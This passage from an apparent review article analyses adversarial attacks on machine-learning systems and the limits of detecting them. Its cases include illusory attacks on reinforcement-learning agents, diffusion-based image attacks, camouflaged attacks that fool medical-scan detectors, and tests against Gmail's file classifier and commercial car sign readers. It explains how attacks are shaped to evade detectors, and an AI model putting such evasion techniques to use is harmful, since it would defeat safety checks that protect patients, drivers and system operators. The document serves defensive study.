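| Not attacked | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Learned illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |

Participants clearly noticed SA-MDP attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no significant difference between illusory attacks and no attack, and concluded that participants could not tell them apart.

The study is too small to show that people suspect clips with illusory attacks no more often than normal clips. The percentages correspond to 54 judgements per cell, which suggests they come from nine of the ten participants. Even if all 108 judgements of each kind of clip were independent, the data would be compatible with people suspecting illusory clips anywhere from 14 percentage points less often to 11 points more often than normal ones. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

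The task was also hard. The CartPole clips were only 10 frames long, and participants rejected a third of the normal clips. An experienced operator who watched the system for an hour might do much better, or might pay less attention than a volunteer looking for differences.

### What the attacker needs

All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the adversary sees the true state at every step, can alter everything the agent observes, and has access to the environment's dynamics. The adversary can therefore generate false observations with the same program that generates the real ones. A real attacker would have to build a model of the machine and its surroundings, and the model's errors would show up as residuals if the defender's model were more accurate.

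A perfect illusory attack also requires some randomness in the environment. If the pole always started in the same position and moved without any randomness, only the true sequence of observations would be consistent with the agent's actions. An earlier version of Franzmeyer and colleagues' paper includes a proof that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack.

The earlier version also shows why checking each step separately isn't enough. Suppose a process passes through B or C, then through D, and ends at E or F with equal probability. Under attack, it ends at E whenever it came through B and at F whenever it came through C. Each step still has its normal probability, so a detector that only compares each observation with the previous one misses the attack. A detector with a longer memory would find ten runs in a row that followed this pattern, which happens by chance once in 1,024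 times.

### Attacks on agents that see images

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that illusory attacks do not scale to agents that rely on camera images. The paper's attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate false images consistent with what the agent has already seen. In one example, a simulated car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. One version of SHIFT removes the pedestrian from the images, and another shows the car a sequence in which it has already passed the crossing.

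SHIFT changes the content of an image, which small-norm attacks can hardly do. In the same driving simulator, a standard attack with an L-infinity budget of 15/255 added visible noise but did not move the pedestrians. Defences that use a diffusion model and the agent's history can remove such noise. Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT broke all known defences and lowered rewards by more than half in various simulated environments. Like Franzmeyer and colleagues, they give the attacker access to the true state, but they also give it access to the agent's policy and defences.

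Their standard of consistency is weaker, though. They call a false image history-aligned if it shows something that could have come next, even if it rarely would. The unconstrained attack in the two-state example passes this test because A and B are both possible, yet a simple count exposes it within 30 episodes. A history-aligned attack may therefore evade a detector that rejects only impossible events but still be caught by one that tracks frequencies.

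Other recent papers test even less of the observation sequence. *CIVA* (2026) uses the illusory attack as a baseline but reduces it to a penalty that keeps each image close to a predicted one. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its attack evades two detectors on three Atari video games, but the detectors examined 1,000 altered states separately. Neither result shows whether comparing observations over time would reveal the attack.

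*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading examples of such detectors failed on anomalies that depend on time, such as noise in which each value is related to the previous one. Evading a detector of this generation is therefore less impressive than the label "state of the art" suggests. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) attributes part of the problem to existing benchmarks, most of which use image classifiers or static data and so leave out how observations depend on the agent's earlier actions. It offers a benchmark made of trajectories instead.

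### Better detectors and protected sensors

Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences alone may not be enough. They call for better detectors, agents trained to use them, and hardware that protects sensors and their connections from tampering. Better detectors could catch attacks that are only approximately consistent, which probably include most that a real attacker could build. They cannot detect a perfect illusory attack without information that the attacker does not control.

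*Detection of Hidden Attacks* mentions two ways for a defender to add such information. The defender can scramble the sensor readings with a secret code, so that an attacker on the connection can't write a valid false reading. This doesn't help if the attacker gets to the readings before they are scrambled. The defender can also add a small random signal, called a watermark, to the machine's commands and check that the readings respond to it. A watermark exposes an attacker who replays old recordings, as Franzmeyer and colleagues say the Stuxnet attack did to an industrial control panel. It would not expose their own attack, because the adversary feeds the agent's real commands, including the watermark, into the simulation that the agent observes.

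A protected sensor does not have this weakness. In the earlier version of their paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues protected some of the CartPole measurements from the adversary and recorded the agent's score, which is 500 without an attack.

| Protected measurements | Ordinary agent | Agent trained against illusory attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The pole's angle and speed | 9.8 | 182 |
| The cart's position and speed | 8.8 | 15.5 |

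Protecting the pole's measurements did not help an agent that had not learned to rely on them. The trained agent scored more than ten times as much with the pole's measurements protected as with the cart's, because it needs information about the pole to keep it upright. Even with the pole's measurements protected, it lost almost two thirds of its normal score.

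## What detectors contribute in a deployed decision system

Experiments often test a detector on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs. In most deployed systems attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. The operator has to respond to each alarm, and some systems have no safe way to do so.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which ten are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average it flags 9.9 of the attacks and about 10,000 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 167 hours to check them all.

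If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The same detector looks much better when attacks are common:

| Attacks per million inputs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
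| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

A second check on the flagged inputs helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. With the same error rates, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the top row to 100 and keep 9.8 of the ten attacks, so about one remaining alarm in 11 would be real. But two checks tend to make mistakes on the same unusual inputs. If the second wrongly confirms half of the false alarms, 5,000 remain, and only about one alarm in 500 is real.

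For half the alarms in the top row to be real, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 ordinary inputs with no false alarms. Many published detectors set their thresholds for a false positive rate of 1 to 5%, often using a few thousand images or fewer.

A detector can still be worth running when most of its alarms are false. Checking 1,000 alarms to find one attack pays off if a successful attack costs more than 1,000 times as much as a check. Some false alarms are useful too, because the model may have got the flagged input wrong without any attacker. In Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras and other sensors, a general-purpose classifier labels a snowy picture of a vehicle as a geyser. (They offer this as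 an illustration, not a test of driving software.)

These figures get worse when the attacker knows about the detector. If evasion cuts the true positive rate to 5%, the operator still gets 10,000 false alarms per million inputs but catches, on average, only one attack per two million inputs.

### What to do with an alarm

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, draw on a study in which they had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They found that many applications have no simple rule for recognising an invalid input, or for responding safely to one. The options differ widely between, for example, a self-driving car, a program that reads medical scans and a bank's fraud check:

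| Response | Vehicle | Medical scan | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | Skip one camera frame and use the next | Repeat the scan | Decline the payment |
| Use a fallback model | Rely on radar and slow down | Run a differently built model | Apply fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount |
| Ask a person | Hand control to a driver, if there is one | Have a radiologist read the scan | Have a clerk phone the customer |
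| Shut down | Stop at the roadside | Go back to unaided reading | Block all payments or let them all through unchecked |

Rejecting one camera frame is harmless if the glitch was brief, but it does little against a sticker on a road sign, because the next frame shows the sticker too. Repeating a scan can help if someone altered the file after the first scan, but not if they can alter the new file in the same way. A fallback model helps only if the altered input does not fool it too.

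Human review suits the scan and the payment, which can usually wait. A distracted driver might need five seconds to take over, and a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time. Stopping isn't always safe either, particularly in a tunnel or a fast lane. Choosing a response is easiest for the fraud check, because a phone call costs little, and hardest for the vehicle, because every response, including doing nothing, risks a collision.

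### Attackers who want an alarm

Some attackers benefit from setting off the detector. If a car brakes whenever its detector flags the road ahead, an attacker can make it brake with a pattern that triggers the detector, without fooling the classifier. Gupta and Passerone describe a similar attack, in which electronic displays showing fake pedestrians or vehicles make cars brake hard. The attack may need only a tiny change to the input, like those Chen and colleagues used to make a digit reader reject almost everything.

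An attacker can also overwhelm the people who check alarms. Suppose the team in the first example can handle 12,000 alarms per million inputs and already gets about 10,000. If an attacker adds 5,000 odd but harmless inputs and the detector flags them all, the team is left with about 3,000 alarms it can't check. The operator can delay those decisions, accept the inputs unchecked or raise the threshold. The last two may let through the attack that the extra alarms were meant to hide.

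Operators can limit how many alarms each account may add to the queue, so that a flood from one doesn't delay the others. They can also choose a milder response, such as slowing a vehicle gradually instead of braking hard. Locking an account is riskier if an attacker can submit inputs in someone else's name, because the attacker can then lock out an honest user, just as they could by repeatedly entering the wrong password.

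### Reviewers who see nothing wrong

A reviewer may examine a correctly flagged image, see nothing unusual and approve the model's wrong answer. This is likely if the reviewer's task is to decide whether someone has altered the image, since the perturbation may be too small to see.

The same reviewer may do well if asked to make the decision again instead of looking for signs of tampering. If the perturbation is invisible, a radiologist who reads the altered scan without knowing the model's answer sees practically the same image as the original, and should reach the same diagnosis as they would have without the attack. Their disagreement with the model then reveals the error.

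Reading a flagged scan from scratch takes a radiologist as much work as reading it without a model. With a false positive rate of 10%, radiologists would reread about a tenth of ordinary scans.

This approach could also help against fraud. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) successfully attacked diagnostic classifiers from three clinical fields, both with and without access to the models' internals. They argue that medicine may be unusually vulnerable, partly because the healthcare economy creates incentives for fraud. If a clinic altered a scan so that an insurer's model detected a disease worth treating, a doctor at the insurer who read the scan independently would probably find no disease.

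### Attacks on medical scans

Detection at first seemed to work well on medical images. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. They attacked the networks with an L-infinity budget of 1/255. The table shows the results for a multi-step attack. The last two columns give the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for two detectors trained on attacked images, one using kernel density and the other local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

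| Images | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Kernel density AUC | LID AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Chest X-ray | 94.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.952 |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.927 |

Attacks on these networks therefore succeeded very easily but were also very easy to detect. Ma and colleagues contrast the small perturbations these attacks needed with the more than 8/255 often needed to attack ordinary photographs. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the larger figure comes from attacks that had to produce one chosen label out of many, whereas an attack on a two-class scan classifier only has to make the label wrong.

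They suggest that large networks designed for varied photographs are more complex than these medical tasks require, which makes their output change sharply when the input changes slightly. Because the networks represent medical images fairly simply, the distortions caused by an attack stand out. The attacks also drew the networks' attention away from the diseased area to irrelevant parts of the image.

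Ma and colleagues found that detectors trained on one attack recognised three others perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 in every test. However, the training and test sets contained attacked versions of the same scans, which weakens this evidence. They also warned that an attack that made better use of the diseased areas might produce activations that look normal.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, found another way to produce normal-looking activations. They began by explaining why ordinary attacks stand out. In a two-class network, an attack that raises the probability $p_1$ of the wrong class pushes each activation in the last hidden layer in proportion to

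$$(1-p_1)(w_{i1}-w_{i0}),$$

where $w_{i1}$ and $w_{i0}$ are the weights that connect activation $i$ to the wrong class and the right one. The weights are fixed and $1-p_1$ is positive, so every step pushes the activation in the same direction. Enough steps take it far outside its normal range.

Small perturbations shift activations especially far in networks that classify medical images. In one experiment, changes of at most 1/256 raised the average activation in a late layer from 0.375 to 2.05 for retina images, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for CIFAR-10 photographs. An attacker can use the same sensitivity to move activations towards normal values. Yao and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the attack, covering all the network's layers at once, for activations that are improbable for the wrong class.

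The table shows the share of attacked images that each detector caught at a generous false positive rate of 10% and the same budget of 1/256. The trained network is a detector that learned from the activations of attacked images.

| Detector | Retina, ordinary attack | Retina, camouflaged | X-ray, ordinary attack | X-ray, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 97% | 21% | 100% | 7% |
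| LID | 100% | 41% | 100% | 2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Trained network | 100% | 13% | 100% | 1% |

The attack still produced the wrong diagnosis for 99.5% of the retina images and 91% of the X-rays. When the attacker knew the network's design but not its parameters, and had a perturbation budget of 4/256, camouflage lowered the attack's success rate on one network from 83% to 68%. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC on that network fell from 1.00 to 0.09.

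The camouflaged scans therefore looked more normal than genuine ones. On retina images, when the attacker had full access, the AUC was 0.064, so flagging unusually low scores instead of high ones would give an AUC of 0.936. This is an easy fix against this version of the attack, but an attacker who learned of it could aim for average scores instead of the lowest possible ones.

The same paper's comparison with rival attacks is less reliable, because one row of results for retina images is identical to a row for a different attack on X-rays. This is almost certainly a copying error.

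Yao, He and colleagues (2023) later extended the method to three-dimensional scans and multi-class networks in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*. They report that it again evaded leading detectors and that three-dimensional scans were even more vulnerable than flat images. They conclude that future defences should make the networks' features more robust. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) offers a benchmark for that approach, comparing adversarially trained diagnostic models.

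### Evidence of real attacks

Published attacks far outnumber known criminal ones. Gupta and Passerone describe researchers who hid cars with printed patches, and others who used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign so that a classifier labelled it 80. Gupta and Passerone call several of these staged cases "real-world demonstrations". The accidents they cite, including a self-driving Uber's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona, illustrate unreliable vision rather than sabotage.

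Studies of computer-network security reach a similar conclusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes work by Apruzzese and colleagues in industry and universities, who could not identify any real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites this finding. It adds that outsiders normally can't see an intrusion detector's gradients or submit test queries to it, and argues that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient-based attacks outweigh their benefits in this field.

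*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In other cases, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

These reviews leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and successful evasions are easy to miss. Criminals also have little reason to explain their methods. But the evidence fits the view of Evtimov and colleagues, who judged from their experience with deployed systems that cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop.

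### Tests on products in use

Researchers have shown that some products are vulnerable, whether or not criminals have exploited them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail checks attachments. A quick scan first looks for known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file type so that Gmail can send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs.

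The researchers had full access to Magika because Google had published it with the same parameters that Gmail used. Changing 13 bytes of a file misled Magika 90% of the time, which could send the file to the wrong scanner. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also got malware past the whole system. They then developed a stronger version of Magika, which Google put into service. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version only 20% of the time.

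The attack targeted the step that chose between the specialised malware scanners, so it did not have to fool the scanners themselves. Evtimov and colleagues likewise found that weaknesses often came from how a program combined several models' outputs. Nasr and colleagues counted the altered bytes mainly to measure how hard the attack was. The count did not matter for stealth, since nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment.

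Commercial cars resisted attacks better than the academic results suggested. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models from popular brands, without access to their software. The attacks tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions.

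A likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the sign stays hidden throughout in only 12% of cases. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Over 20 independent chances, a fake that works 10% of the time has an 88% probability of being detected as a sign at least once. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real video frames are not independent.

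Wang and colleagues calculated that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time once they accounted for the car's memory, even if the attacker had full access to the model. The memory is not a detector, and testing the classifier alone would not have shown its effect.

### What official texts ask for

The latest edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025, provides shared terms for attacks and defences that are voluntary for companies. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which combines predictions for many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification (which proves that no small change can succeed) as the three main types of defence that have held up against evasion, and does not include detection among them.

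Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no required detection rate, and a detector without a planned response would cover only part of that list.

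Article 15 also applies to fewer systems than one might expect. The Act exempts fraud detection from its list of high-risk financial uses and leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-approval laws, so of the three examples above, the medical scan is most likely to be covered. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

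### Detection alongside other defences

Unlike detection, adversarial training lets the system still give an answer, which matters most when it has no safe way to refuse. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Gupta and Passerone note that it can also make it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This loss of privacy is a serious drawback for a model trained on patients' scans.

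A detector is easier to update than the model it protects. Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a model can disrupt other software that relies on its outputs, and sometimes requires running the old and new versions side by side. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and guarding it with separate defences, which engineers can quickly revise when a new attack appears. They also warn that models trained to reject invalid inputs are brittle, because there is little data on what attackers will try.

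Independent sensors force an attacker to falsify several readings consistently. According to Gupta and Passerone's survey, a printed patch can fool a camera, whereas fooling lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, takes a calibrated laser. A car can compare the sensors' decisions if each sensor reaches its own first, but if the car merges the data earlier, an error in one sensor can spread to the combined data. Sensors may also share a weakness, as with one patch in the survey that hid people from both ordinary and infrared cameras. Another attack fooled systems that combine cameras with lidar by keeping the two sensors' readings consistent.

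Limits on access make an imperfect detector more useful. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding unnoticed, a 30% chance of raising an alarm and a 60% chance of doing neither. With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds. If the service closes an account at its first alarm, an attacker with one account has a 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, chance of success, and an attacker with five accounts has a 76% chance.

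If adversarial training cuts the success rate of each attempt from 10% to 2%, and the chance of an alarm stays at 30%, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 6% with one account and 28% with five. These figures assume the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, but attackers can use refusals to improve their next query.

False alarms also affect honest users. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who submits 100 ordinary inputs has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so closing accounts at the first alarm would soon drive most customers away. Waiting for a third alarm reduces an honest user's risk of losing the account to 8%. However, it also raises the success rate from 25% to 58% for the attacker who has one account and faces a model without adversarial training.
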